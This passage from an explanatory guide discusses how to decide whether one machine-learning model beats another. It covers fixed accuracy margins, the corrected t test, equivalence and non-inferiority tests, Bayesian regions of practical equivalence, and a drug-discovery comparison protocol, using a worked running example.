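Zeng and colleagues recommend SHARP as the default for a single dataset, and the corrected t test as a reasonable alternative, especially when the sample is small. Of the six studies in their survey that used a test allowing for overlapping splits, four used the corrected t test.

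For a comparison like the running example, the corrected t test is more practical because the ten splits already exist and the test needs only the ten paired differences and the sizes of the training and test sets. Given the benchmark results, test sets of 20% are also safer than 10%. Because the true correlation may be higher than 0.2, a p-value just below 0.05 is weak evidence. With ten splits, a p-value of exactly 0.05 would rise to about 0.10 if the correlation were 0.3.

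SHARP makes more sense when the dataset is large enough that halving it barely changes how well the algorithms perform, and when several hundred training runs are feasible. A researcher who can run each algorithm only once is left with McNemar's test, whose conclusion applies only to the two fitted models.

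## How well does a fixed margin such as 5% separate better models from noise?

A researcher who uses a fixed margin doesn't run a significance test. They choose a number δ, such as 5 points, and declare A better only if its mean score exceeds B's by more than δ:

$$\bar a-\bar b>\delta.$$

With a fixed margin, two models count as tied if neither leads by that much, so a 5-point margin makes A's 2.2-point lead in the running example a tie. Bouthillier and colleagues describe this rule as a typical way to conclude that one algorithm is better, and note that papers often leave the threshold implicit.

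### What "5%" can mean

When the scores are percentages themselves, a margin of 5% is ambiguous. The table shows three readings for B's score of 81.7%.

| Reading | A must score more than | Verdict on A's 83.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 86.7% | Tie |
| 5% of B's score | 85.8% | Tie |
| 5% fewer errors than B | 82.6% | A is better |

The first two readings give similar margins here but not at low scores. If B scores 40%, 5% of its score is only 2 points, so papers should state the margin in points.

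The 5-point margin is also easy to confuse with the 5% significance level, which is a false positive rate. The margin is a minimum lead, and it excludes smaller leads however precisely the researcher has measured them. Someone who writes "differences under 5% are not significant" is confusing the two.

### Margins in published work

Some published margins are much smaller than 5 points. Olson, La Cava and colleagues (2017) compared 13 algorithms on 165 datasets in *Data-driven advice for applying machine learning to bioinformatics problems*. They counted one algorithm as outperforming another on a dataset only if its balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was at least 1% higher. They called this a minimal threshold for improvement and noted that a simpler algorithm is often preferable when it does about as well. They also ran a significance test on the algorithms' rankings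 across all the datasets.

Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, use a Bayesian test that treats two classifiers as practically equivalent if their accuracies differ by less than 1 percentage point. They call this margin a sensible default but say that no limits are uniquely correct, and they suggest that researchers who are unsure show how the results change with other margins. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) uses a 2-point margin to argue that a detector of fake content is equally accurate on different kinds of material.

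With a margin of 1 or 2 points, A would count as better than B in the running example. A researcher who chooses the margin after seeing the scores can therefore determine the result of the comparison.

### The case for a margin

The main argument for a margin is that, with enough data, a significance test will detect any difference, however small. Suppose A is truly 0.2 percentage points more accurate than B, and the models disagree in correctness on 20% of cases. With a million test cases, the expected lead is more than four standard errors from zero, so a test would almost always find it significant. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, makes the same point about large samples, and Corani and colleagues give it as a reason for their margin. Few people would replace a working system to gain 0.2 points, and a margin can reflect that.

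A fixed margin needs only the two means, so readers can apply it to a published table. Researchers can choose it before they see any results. Running more splits can make almost any lead significant in the ordinary t test, but it doesn't help a small lead exceed the margin.

Comparing means without a margin can produce winners that mean very little. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compares language models on sets of 98 questions in Korean, English and Hindi. A different model came first in each language, each time by one question. When the researchers ran one of the models twice on all 294 questions, its score changed by three questions. The largest gap between the top two models in any of the paper's comparisons was 2.7 points, so a 5-point margin would have counted them as tied every time.

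#### Do small gains survive on new data?

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, gives another reason to ignore small gains: the cases a model is used on usually differ from those in the study, and he argues that these differences can be larger than the gap between simple and sophisticated methods.

One of Hand's examples uses 92,258 customers who took out two-year loans from a UK bank between 1993 and 1997. Hand trained a decision tree and a simple linear classifier on 2,500 early customers, then applied both to later ones. The tree did better at first, but its advantage began to fade around the 40,000th customer. The bank would have had to wait two years to learn which early customers repaid their loans. By then it would have been lending to about the 40,000th customer, so the tree's advantage would have begun to fade just as the bank could start using it.

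Hand describes several other problems with the same effect. One hospital's patients may differ from another's. A bank sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it accepted. Some recorded labels are wrong, and some definitions are arbitrary, such as treating a customer as in default after three months of missed payments when four might be as reasonable.

These arguments are a good reason to distrust small gains, but they don't justify a particular margin, because a 1-point lead may last for years in a stable setting and a 6-point lead may disappear in a changing one.

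Two published replies qualify Hand's argument. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, describes a method for comparing classifiers when nobody knows how common each class will be or how serious each kind of mistake is. Holte calls this an important exception, because that uncertainty then no longer makes a small gain irrelevant. *Comment* points out that error rates tend to be similar partly because of how error rate is defined. A prediction counts as correct whether the model gave the right class a probability of 51% or 99%, so a model with much better probabilities may have nearly the same accuracy as another, and a margin on accuracy would count the two as tied.

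### The same margin at different scores

A 5-point gain in accuracy removes an eighth of the errors if it starts from 60%, but all of them if it starts from 95%. If B already scores 96%, no model can beat it by 5 points. Wainer similarly considers a rise from 96% to 98% more impressive than one from 76% to 78%.

*EPP* (2019) compares two machine-learning competitions scored by AUC. In both, the gap between first and second place was about 0.0003. In a fraud-detection contest, where the best AUC was 0.956, the gap was 0.7% of the distance from the best score to a perfect one. In a marketing contest, where the best AUC was 0.804, it was 0.2%.

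A 5-point margin can hide a large relative difference in error rates, as Hand's own table shows. It compares a simple linear classifier with the best published method on ten randomly chosen datasets, and the gap is under 5 points on seven of them. On one of the seven, a dataset of congressional votes, the linear classifier gets 4.6% of cases wrong and the best method 2.7%. A 5-point margin counts them as tied, although the linear classifier makes about 70% more mistakes. Hand argues that such a gap still affects few cases and may disappear in practice.

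Noise also depends on accuracy. With 200 test cases, the binomial standard deviation of a single model's accuracy is about 3.5 points at 60% and 1.5 points at 95%. So chance can easily produce a 5-point gap at 60% accuracy but rarely does at 95%.

A margin on relative error accounts for differences in baseline scores but makes noise a bigger problem. For a model with 95% accuracy, 5% fewer errors is a gain of 0.25 percentage points, or half a case in a test set of 200.

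### The same margin at different sample sizes

Suppose two models are equally good and disagree in correctness on 20% of cases, with each being the correct one half the time. On n test cases, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2}{n}},$$

which is 10 points with 20 cases, 3.2 with 200 and 1 with 2,000. The table shows how often the gap on a single test set exceeds 5 points, using the normal approximation. The first column of results counts a lead by either model, and the others count only leads by A.

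| Test cases | Equally good | A truly 3 points better | A truly 5 points better | A truly 8 points better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62% | 42% | 50% | 62% |
| 200 | 11% | 26% | 50% | 83% |
| 2,000 | Almost 0% | 2% | 50% | Almost 100% |

With 20 test cases, a 5% margin gives little protection against noise. The approximation is rough at that size because each case is worth exactly 5 points. The exact chance that one of two equally good models leads the other by more than 5 points is 44%, and the chance of a lead of at least 5 points is 80%.

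With 2,000 cases, the margin can instead miss real improvements. If A is truly 3 points better, it will typically be the only correct model on about 230 cases, and B on about 170. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.003 for those counts, so the gain is clear, yet the observed gain falls short of the margin 98% of the time. That is the right outcome for someone who has no use for a 3-point gain, but someone who chose the margin only to guard against noise would lose a real improvement.

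When the true gap between two models equals the margin, the measured gap exceeds the margin about half the time at any sample size, because it is as likely to fall above the true gap as below it. More data makes the result more reliable only when the true gap is clearly larger or smaller than the margin.

How well a fixed margin works also depends on how often the models disagree, which Christodoulou and colleagues call a key factor in false claims. With 200 cases, equally good models that disagree on 5% of cases almost never differ by more than 5 points, but those that disagree on 40% differ by that much about 26% of the time. The metric matters too. Among the medical imaging papers that Christodoulou and colleagues examined, those on outlining organs or tumors were less likely to have made false claims than those on classifying images, although their test sets were much smaller (a median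 of 62 images). A classified image is only right or wrong, so it gives less information than an outline, which can be checked at every pixel.

A small margin doesn't solve the problem either. Olson and colleagues list one dataset with 88 patients, where one more correct prediction in the smaller class is enough to pass their 1% margin. Another has 7,200 cases, where the same margin is far harder to pass by chance. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* randomly split each of four sets of 2,560 test samples in half. For two of the sets, the 99% interval for the gap in accuracy between the halves was wider than the 2-point margin, although the halves differed only by chance.

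#### With repeated splits

Averaging over splits reduces the noise, but a fixed margin still behaves differently on small and large datasets. In the running example, with ten 80:20 splits of 1,000 cases, the standard error of A's lead was 1.35 points, allowing for the overlap between splits. With that standard error, two equally good algorithms would almost never differ by more than 5 points. But if A's true lead is 2.2 points, its measured lead would exceed the margin only about 2% of the time, while the corrected t test would detect the lead about 30% of the time.

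If the noise variance is inversely proportional to dataset size, the standard error with 100 cases would be about 4.3 points. Equally good algorithms would then differ by more than 5 points in about a quarter of comparisons.

With 1,000 cases, a lead must reach 3.1 points to be significant under the corrected t test. This threshold rises as the dataset gets smaller, reaching 5 points at about 370 cases. With fewer cases than that, a 5-point margin accepts some leads that are not significant under the test, and with more cases it rejects some that are.

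### A margin against a win rate

Bouthillier and colleagues used a simulation to measure how often a margin gives the wrong answer. They took the variability of scores from their five tasks and simulated 50 results for each of two algorithms, A and B, with A ranging from slightly worse than B to far better.

They set the margin at 1.9952σ, where σ is the standard deviation of one algorithm's scores. They got the multiplier by fitting to the average improvements listed on Papers with Code, a website that collected published results, so the margin reflects the size of gains that researchers usually publish. In the running example, σ is about 2.7 points, so the margin would be about 5.4 points, close to the 5-point rule.

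They compared the margin with a rule of their own, which uses the probability of outperforming. This is the probability that A scores higher than B on the same split:

1. Calculate the share of splits that A wins.
2. Draw the same number of splits at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and calculate the share again. Repeat this many times and take the range of the middle 95% of the shares. This is a percentile bootstrap interval.
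3. If the lower end of the interval is 0.5 or less, draw no conclusion, because noise could explain the result.
4. If the upper end is 0.75 or less, the advantage is too small to matter.
5. Otherwise, declare A better.

| Rule | False positives | Missed improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, one result per algorithm | About 10% | About 75% |
| Margin, mean of 50 results | Under 5% | About 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, 50 results | About 5% | About 30% |

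Applying the margin to the mean of 50 results detected improvements less often than any other method, even applying it to a single result. A single result is so noisy that a modest improvement sometimes exceeds the margin by luck, and averaging removes that noise.

#### Why the margin missed so much

The simulation counts A as a real improvement if it wins at least 75% of the time. If the two algorithms' scores vary independently and normally, each with standard deviation σ, the probability that A wins is

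$$P(A>B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where Δ is the true gap and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about 0.95σ, so the margin of 2σ is about twice as large as the smallest improvement that counts. The mean difference over 50 results has a standard error of only 0.2σ, so a gap of 0.95σ has practically no chance of passing. A would have to win about 92% of the time to have an even chance. The high miss rate is therefore mostly a result of where the researchers set the margin.

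A lower margin would have done much better. With a margin of 0.95σ, equally good algorithms would almost never pass, because the margin is nearly five standard errors from zero. An algorithm that wins 82% of the time would pass in about 96% of comparisons. Bouthillier and colleagues also say that the threshold is the main problem, and that a t test differs from the margin rule only in calculating the threshold from the variance and the number of results.

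The simulation also somewhat favors the proposed rule, since it defines a real improvement by the same 0.75 cut-off that the rule uses. But it shows that the margin inferred from published gains is too high to detect many improvements that are consistent from run to run.

The false positive rate of about 5% for the probability of outperforming assumes independent results, but results from overlapping splits are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2 and unlimited splits of one dataset, the rule would declare one of two equally good algorithms better in about 18% of datasets. The ordinary t test would do so in nearly all of them. The rule has fewer false positives because a dataset that only slightly favors one algorithm gives it a win rate just above 0.5, below the 0.75 cut-off.

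#### Both rules on the running example

Model A won eight of the ten splits, so its estimated probability of outperforming B is 0.8, with a bootstrap interval from 0.5 to 1.0. The lower end is not above 0.5, so the result is inconclusive under the rule. With nine wins, the interval would start at 0.7 and A would count as better.

A doesn't count as better under the 5-point margin either, but a researcher who uses the margin reports a tie, which suggests that the gap is too small to matter. The probability of outperforming supports only the weaker conclusion that ten splits are too few to tell. Bouthillier and colleagues calculate that, with both error rates at 5%, detecting a win rate of 0.75 takes 29 runs and detecting a win rate of 0.55 takes more than 700.

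Like any win count, the probability of outperforming ignores how large the wins are. A would therefore count as better under the rule even if it had won every split by only 0.1 points, which a margin prevents.

### A margin taken from data

Instead of choosing a round number, Wainer (2016), in *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets*, derived a margin from how much error rates change on new data:

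1. Divide each dataset into two halves with the same class proportions.
2. Tune and train each algorithm on one half, and measure its error rate on the other.
3. Swap the halves and measure the error rate again.
4. Take the difference between the two error rates. Both come from the same algorithm, so this shows how much its error changes with different data.
5. Take the median of these differences over all 115 datasets, using only the three best algorithms on each.

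The median was 0.0112, or 1.12 percentage points. Wainer also compared the error rate that cross-validation predicted from one half of the data with the actual error rate on the other half, and the median difference was 1.34 points. He used the smaller figure and advised against worrying about gains of less than 1%, since new data is likely to change the error rate by that much.

As a check, Wainer looked at a Kaggle competition on telling cats from dogs, which scored each entry on two test sets. The median difference between the two scores among the top 50 entries was 0.68 points. Wainer regards this as a lower bound because the two test sets overlapped.

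The 2016 paper's threshold is better grounded than 5 points, but it has several weaknesses. The paper acknowledges that the threshold has no theoretical backing and depends on whether the 115 datasets represent the problems people meet in practice.

One problem with a single threshold of 1.12 points is that it combines datasets of very different sizes. For an algorithm that is 84% accurate, noise from the test cases alone would produce a median change between halves of about 3.5 points for a dataset of 200 cases, 1.6 points for 1,000 and 0.5 points for 10,000. The threshold is therefore too low for the smallest of these datasets and too high for the largest.

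Another problem is that the 1.12-point threshold is the median change. When the same algorithm is tested twice on different data, its scores differ by more than that about half the time, so a lead just above the threshold can easily be noise.

The threshold also describes changes in one algorithm's error rate, whereas a comparison depends on the gap between two algorithms. A harder sample lowers both scores, so one algorithm can keep a 1-point lead even when each score moves by several points.

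A's lead of 2.2 points counts as a real difference under Wainer's threshold but as a tie under the 5-point margin. The choice of threshold also affects the result in the 2016 paper. Its Bayesian analysis gives a probability of 0.83 that random forests and one type of support vector machine differ by less than 1.12 points, and 0.51 that they differ by less than 0.56 points.

### A margin scaled to the noise

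In 2022, Wainer proposed a margin that changes with the data. Two algorithms tie on a dataset if their mean paired difference is at most 0.4 times the standard deviation of the paired differences. In the running example, the margin is 0.4 × 2.29, or 0.92 points, so A wins.

The figure of 0.4 comes from a power calculation. If a researcher accepts a 30% chance of a false positive and a 30% chance of a false negative, detecting a paired difference of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 15 results. Cross-validation in machine learning usually produces three to ten results, so Wainer considers it safe to call differences below 0.4 ties. For 10-fold cross-validation repeated ten times, he suggests a threshold of 0.2.

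This margin adapts to noisy datasets, but it often mistakes noise for a real difference. With ten independent results, one of two equally good algorithms would beat the other by this margin about 24% of the time. With ten 80:20 splits and a correlation of 0.2, that rises to about half. Wainer uses the margin to count wins, losses and ties across many datasets, where an error on one dataset matters less. It isn't strict enough to decide a comparison on a single dataset.

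## How can a margin and a test be used together?

A fixed margin sets how large a lead must be to matter but doesn't account for noise. A significance test accounts for noise but only checks whether the lead differs from zero, which is rarely all people need to know. To use both, a researcher can compute a confidence interval for the mean paired difference and check where it lies relative to zero and the margin.

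*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) gives examples of the problems with using a test alone. It compares two simple classifiers, naive Bayes and a refinement of it called AODE, using the corrected t test on ten rounds of 10-fold cross-validation. On a hepatitis dataset, the classifiers' average accuracies differed by only 0.2 points, yet the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.048).

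A large p-value can be just as misleading. On two other datasets, the p-values were 0.62 and 0.60. On the first, nearly all the differences were smaller than 1 point, which suggests that the classifiers are about equally good. On the second, the differences were much more spread out, so there was not enough evidence to tell which classifier was better or whether they were close.

### Reading an interval against zero and the margin

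The table shows the four possible readings for a margin of 2 points when model A is ahead. When B is ahead, swap A and B.

| Reading | Where the interval lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A is better by more than the margin | Entirely above the margin | 2.6 to 5.8 |
| A is better, by an unclear amount | Above zero, but on both sides of the margin | 0.7 to 3.9 |
| Equivalent | Entirely between −2 and 2 | −1.2 to 1.5 |
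| Undecided | Includes zero and extends beyond the margin | −0.9 to 5.3 |

An interval from 0.3 to 1.6 would be both above zero and inside the margins. Model A would then be better, but by too little to matter, as in the hepatitis example.

The last interval in the table is the 95% interval from the running example, computed with the corrected standard error of 1.35 points. With a 2-point margin, the comparison is undecided. A researcher who compared only the mean difference of 2.2 points with the margin would have declared A better, and one who looked only at the p-value of 0.14 might have reported a tie.

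Calling a non-significant difference a tie is a common mistake. Clarke, Cmelo and colleagues (2026), in *The Tsetlin Machine*, compared a new method for predicting the activity of molecules with two established ones. They labeled the new method "Better" if it was significantly ahead of both, "Worse" if it was significantly behind either, and "Equivalent" otherwise. They chose this rule to avoid favoring their own method, and it does make "Better" harder to reach. But the noisier a comparison is, the more often the rule produces "Equivalent". In one dataset, only 1.4% of the 2,294 molecules were active, so each test fold contained only six or seven active molecules. A large difference could easily go undetected there, so "Undecided" would be a more accurate label.

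### Testing against a margin

Each reading corresponds to a test. The corrected t test normally compares the mean difference with zero, but Benavoli and colleagues write the formula so that it works for any value. Subtracting a margin m instead of zero gives three useful tests, all with the same standard error and degrees of freedom as the original.

#### The equivalence test

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. One has the null hypothesis that A is better than B by m or more, and the other that A is worse than B by m or more. If the researcher can reject both, the true difference must lie between −m and m. The two statistics are

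$$t_1=\frac{m-\bar d}{SE},\qquad t_2=\frac{\bar d+m}{SE},$$

and both must exceed the one-sided cut-off, which is 1.83 for ten splits at the 0.05 level. In the running example with a 5-point margin, t₁ is 2.07 and t₂ is 5.32. The larger of the two p-values counts, which here is 0.034, so A and B are equivalent within 5 points.

Running the two one-sided tests gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% interval lies inside the margins. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on its own side. The true difference can't be above m and below −m at once, so the chance of wrongly concluding equivalence is at most 5%, if the standard error is right. In the running example, the 90% interval runs from −0.3 to 4.7, so the result supports equivalence within 5 points but not within 4 or 1.

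An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. A small, noisy experiment tends to end in "no significant difference" under an ordinary test but without a conclusion under an equivalence test, because noise makes the interval too wide to fit inside the margins. Even if the mean difference in the running example had been exactly zero, the 90% interval would have run from −2.5 to 2.5, so with this much noise the experiment could not have shown equivalence within 1 point whatever the mean difference. The standard error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases. With ten splits, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 1 point for two equally good algorithms would require a standard error of about 0.3 instead of 1.35, which takes about 18 times as much data, or roughly 18,000 cases.

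Corani and colleagues point out that a researcher can't establish that two models are equivalent by testing whether their difference is 1 point, then whether it is −1 point, and finding no significant result either time. The equivalence test works because it requires two significant results.

Underestimating the standard error leads to false claims of equivalence as well as of difference. With the textbook standard error of 0.72, the 90% interval in the running example would run from 0.9 to 3.5, and the models would appear equivalent within 4 points. The corrected interval also depends on the assumed correlation of 0.2 between splits. If the true correlation were above about 0.26, the claim of equivalence within 5 points would fail too.

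#### The non-inferiority test

Sometimes a new model only has to be about as good as the old one, because it is cheaper, faster or easier to explain. The researcher then needs only the one-sided test whose null hypothesis is that the new model is worse by m or more. Drug trials usually use a p-value cut-off of 0.025 for this test, which amounts to checking that the lower end of the 95% interval is above −m.

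Suppose A is the cheaper model in the running example, and its users would accept a loss of up to 1 point. The statistic is (2.2 + 1)/1.35 = 2.37, with a p-value of 0.021, so A passes. The data show that A is unlikely to be more than a point worse than B, but not that it is better.

If B is the cheaper model, the same data are much less favorable. B is 2.2 points behind, so it cannot pass with a 1-point margin. With a 5-point margin, the p-value is 0.034, which passes at the 0.05 level but not at 0.025. The researcher has to decide which model is the challenger before looking at the scores.

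#### The test for superiority by a margin

To show that A is better by more than m, the researcher tests the null hypothesis that its lead is m or less:

$$t=\frac{\bar d-m}{SE}.$$

With a 1-point margin, the running example gives t = 0.89 and a one-sided p-value of 0.20. For the lower end of the 95% interval to exceed the margin, A's measured lead would have to be about 4.1 points, the margin plus 3.1 points for noise. With a 5-point margin, it would have to be about 8.1 points.

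The fixed-margin rule from the previous section is this test with a cut-off of zero, since it accepts any measured lead above the margin m. It therefore passes half the time when the true lead equals m.

### The region of practical equivalence

Benavoli and colleagues argue that researchers want the probability that one classifier is better, which a p-value does not provide. They use the Bayesian correlated t test, which Corani and Benavoli introduced in 2015. The test starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each difference between the classifiers is before the experiment, and updates it with the results to give a posterior distribution.

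The test assumes that the paired differences are normally distributed and equally correlated with one another. The correlation can't be estimated from the data, so the test uses Nadeau and Bengio's value, the fraction of the data held out for testing. With a prior that treats all differences as equally plausible, the posterior for the true difference is a t distribution centered on the measured mean, with the corrected standard error as its scale and K − 1 degrees of freedom.

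The analyst then marks a region of practical equivalence (ROPE) around zero and calculates the probabilities that A is better by more than the region's limit, that the difference is inside the region, and that B is better by more than the limit. Benavoli and colleagues use a region of ±1 point for classifiers. In the running example, the posterior is centered on 2.2 with a scale of 1.35 and nine degrees of freedom. With a region of ±1, the probability is about 0.80 that A is practically better, 0.18 that the models are practically equivalent, and 0.02 that B is practically better.

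Benavoli and colleagues suggest declaring a verdict when one of the three probabilities exceeds 0.95. They derive this threshold by assigning a loss of 20 to a wrong verdict and 1 to no verdict, so a verdict is worthwhile only if its chance of being wrong is below 1/20. The running example doesn't meet this standard with a ±1 region. If the loss for a wrong verdict were less than five times the loss for no verdict, the same reasoning would favor declaring A better.

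#### How it differs from the tests

With this prior, the Bayesian calculation gives the same numbers as the corrected t test. The probability that B is better is 0.07, which is also the one-sided p-value. The probability that A leads by more than 1 point is 0.80, which is one minus the p-value of 0.20 from the test for superiority by 1 point. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that only the interpretation changes. The Bayesian version therefore has the same weaknesses as the corrected t test, including its reliance on an assumed correlation.

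The Bayesian rule for equivalence is slightly stricter than the equivalence test. The test requires the probability beyond each margin to be below 0.05, while the Bayesian rule requires the two probabilities to sum to less than 0.05. If 4% of the posterior lay beyond each margin, the equivalence test would pass, but the Bayesian probability of equivalence would be only 0.92, below the required 0.95.

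#### What it changed in practice

Benavoli and colleagues compared five classifiers in pairs on 54 datasets, which gave 540 comparisons. They applied both the corrected t test and the Bayesian test with a ±1 region.

| Corrected t test | Comparisons | Practically different | Practically equivalent | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 199 | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant | 341 | 0 | 74 | 267 |

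More than a quarter of the significant differences were not confirmed as practical differences. The Bayesian test found equivalence in 74 (22%) of the comparisons where the t test found no significant difference, but 40 of these came from a single pair, a decision tree and a slightly modified version of it. Among the other nine pairs, the share was 12%. It is hard to show that two really different algorithms are equivalent within a point on one dataset, and most comparisons were inconclusive.

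### Does the width of the region decide the result?

The obvious objection to a region of practical equivalence is that the analyst chooses its width, and the conclusion can depend on that choice. The running example shows how much:

| Region | B practically better | Equivalent | A practically better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 point | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| ±2 points | under 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| ±3 points | under 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
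| ±5 points | under 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

An analyst would choose a margin of ±1 to show that A is better and ±5 to show a tie. The analyst could also choose the margins in the three tests above to get a desired result.

Corani and colleagues respond to this objection by advising researchers to try several margins. They did this when comparing the decision tree with its modified version. The modified version was slightly more accurate on most of the 54 datasets, so a Wilcoxon test across datasets found a significant difference. The Bayesian model gave a probability of 1 that the two were practically equivalent, and the result stayed the same when they halved the margin to ±0.5 points.

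Showing several widths lets readers see whether the choice of width matters. It makes no difference for the two trees but matters a great deal for the running example, where the full table is a less misleading summary than any single row. Readers can also find the row that matches the smallest difference they care about. The objection applies equally to an ordinary significance test, which has a region of zero width, and few researchers would defend zero as the smallest difference that matters.

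### Using results from several datasets

Corani and colleagues also built a hierarchical version for comparing two classifiers on many datasets. It assumes that each dataset's true difference between the classifiers is drawn from a common distribution, and it estimates both that distribution and the individual differences. It can then predict how the classifiers would compare on a new dataset.

This pulls each dataset's estimate toward the average, which Corani and colleagues call shrinkage. In the simplest case, the weight on a dataset's own result is

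$$w=\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+SE^2},$$

where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the true differences across datasets. Suppose A had beaten B by 0.5 points on average over many other datasets, and the true differences had a standard deviation of 1 point. With the standard error of 1.35 from the running example, w is 0.35, and A's estimated lead would fall from 2.2 to about 1.1 points. In one of Corani and colleagues' simulations, shrinkage cut the mean squared error of the estimates by more than half.

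They also simulated pairs of classifiers whose accuracy differed by an average of half a point, which is inside the ±1 region. With 50 datasets, the Wilcoxon test found a significant difference in about 25% of the simulations. The hierarchical model found the classifiers equivalent in about 40% and never found them different. However, it had less power than the Wilcoxon test to detect real differences only slightly outside the region. The two methods had similar power once the average difference was above 2 points.

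The choice of statistical model can matter as much as the width of the region. Benavoli and colleagues compared AODE with a decision tree using two Bayesian methods and the same ±1 region. The first method uses only the average difference on each dataset, and gave a probability of 0.91 that AODE was practically better. The second, a hierarchical model that also uses the noise within each dataset, gave a probability of 0.46 that AODE was practically better and 0.51 that the two were practically equivalent. Benavoli and colleagues prefer the hierarchical model because it uses more of the data.

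### How to justify a margin

A margin is more convincing if the researcher can justify it, and the best justification is usually the cost of errors. Suppose A costs $30,000 a year more to run than B, the system handles 200,000 cases a year, and each wrong prediction costs $10. Each point of accuracy prevents 2,000 errors a year and saves $20,000, so A has to be 1.5 points more accurate than B to cover its extra cost. In the running example, the probability that A is at least 1.5 points better is about 0.69.

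That is far from 0.95, but someone who has to choose a model today can't wait for a conclusive result. The best estimate of A's lead is 0.7 points above break-even, or about $14,000 a year, so A is the better bet. The stricter standard is for published claims, because a false one can mislead many people.

#### Measurement noise

Some people argue for basing the margin on the accuracy of the dataset's measurements. A reader made this case in a comment on *Even More Thoughts on ML Method Comparisons* (2025), a drug discovery post on the blog Practical Cheminformatics. The reader wrote that if laboratory measurements can be off by a factor of three, small but significant differences between models can become irrelevant, and detailed statistics are "like cutting your lawn with a scalpel". The reader suggested using a wider cut-off for treating models as equivalent and reporting model scores with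 no more digits than the measurements justify. The blogger replied that good models are still possible with typical experimental error, and that the error doesn't remove the need for a careful comparison.

Random errors in individual measurements largely average out over a large test set, so they don't make a small average difference between models meaningless, but they do shrink it. For example, with two classes and 10% of the test labels wrong at random, a true accuracy lead of 5 percentage points appears as a lead of 4. Systematic errors, such as one laboratory always measuring too high, don't average out, and a model may gain its lead by learning them. A margin is a reasonable protection against that.

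#### Earlier gains

A team can set its margin by looking at which improvements it has acted on before. If it replaced a model last year to gain 1.5 points, it would be inconsistent to call a 3-point gain negligible this year, unless switching has become more expensive. Published gains are a worse guide, since a margin based on them missed most real improvements in Bouthillier and colleagues' simulation. Wainer's threshold of about 1 point, which reflects how much error rates change on new data, is a sensible fallback when the team knows nothing about costs.

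#### Clinical trials

Drug regulators require companies to choose and justify a non-inferiority margin before a trial starts. The margin can't be larger than the benefit the existing drug reliably has over a placebo, or a useless new drug could pass. Companies usually choose a smaller margin so that the new drug has to keep a good part of that benefit, and they use medical judgment to decide how much it may lose.

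The same reasoning applies to classifiers. Suppose that always predicting the most common class would be 75% accurate in the running example. B's accuracy of 81.7% is then 6.7 points better than using no model. With a 5-point margin, a cheaper replacement could lose about three quarters of that advantage and still count as no worse. To preserve half of the advantage, the margin would have to be about 3.4 points.

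### A protocol from drug discovery

Ash, Wognum and colleagues (2025), in *Practically Significant Method Comparison Protocols for Machine Learning*, wrote guidelines for comparing models that predict the properties of small molecules, such as how well they dissolve. Most of them worked for drug companies. They recommend the following for datasets of 500 to 100,000 molecules:

1. Run 5-fold cross-validation five times with different folds, which gives 25 results per method, and don't average them.
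2. Compare the methods with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which takes into account that all methods faced the same folds. Follow it with Tukey's HSD test, which compares every pair of methods and keeps the chance of any false positive across all the pairs at 5%.
3. Explain why a significant difference matters in practice, using a measure that reflects how people will use the model.
4. Plot the comparisons, with the size of the differences, instead of only printing a table of averages.

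The 5×5 cross-validation design was chosen after an experiment with nested cross-validation as the reference, a method that is more accurate but needs much more computation. The 5×5 design estimated the variance more stably and accurately than Dietterich's 5×2 design or McNemar's test.

#### Practical significance

Ash and colleagues define a practically significant difference as one that would change a scientist's decisions, such as which molecules to make. In their example, three models predicted the solubility of 2,173 compounds. The difference in average error between ChemProp, a neural network, and LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, was statistically significant but hard to interpret. They therefore counted how many of the compounds with good solubility each model would have kept. ChemProp kept 17 percentage points more of them than LightGBM, with an interval of 15 to 19, a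 difference that would clearly matter to a chemist.

They also recommend comparing every model's score with the best and worst realistic scores. The lower limit is the score of a model that always predicts the average or the most common class. The upper limit comes from the noise in the laboratory measurements. A common type of drug activity measurement is typically off by a factor of about two, so a model with a smaller average error than that is suspicious.

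When researchers don't know what difference matters, they sometimes use Cohen's d, which divides the difference by the standard deviation of the scores. A value of 0.8 or more counts as large. Ash and colleagues mention it as a last resort, and the running example shows why. A's lead gives a d of 0.81, which counts as large even though the lead is a tie under a 5-point margin. Larger test sets would make the scores less noisy and so increase d, even if A's lead stayed the same.

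The protocol doesn't include a test against a margin. Researchers first test whether a difference is significant, then argue about whether it matters. The recommended plot also repeats the mistake described above. Methods that don't differ significantly from the best one appear in gray and are described as equivalent to it. The *Practical Cheminformatics* post by co-author Patrick Walters uses the same plot and wording for eight combinations of models and molecular descriptions.

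#### Are 25 results independent enough?

The protocol's main statistical weakness is its claim that the 25 results are "sufficiently independent". An ordinary t test treats them as 25 separate experiments, although all five rounds use the same molecules. Under the assumption behind the corrected t test, the ordinary test's standard error is too small by a factor of about 2.4. The ordinary test would then give a significant result in about 40% of comparisons between equally good methods, instead of 5%.

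With only two methods, the recommended analysis is the same as an ordinary paired t test, so this figure applies directly. Tukey's test doesn't solve the problem because it corrects for the number of methods, not for overlapping data. More rounds would make the problem worse, as Zeng and colleagues found.

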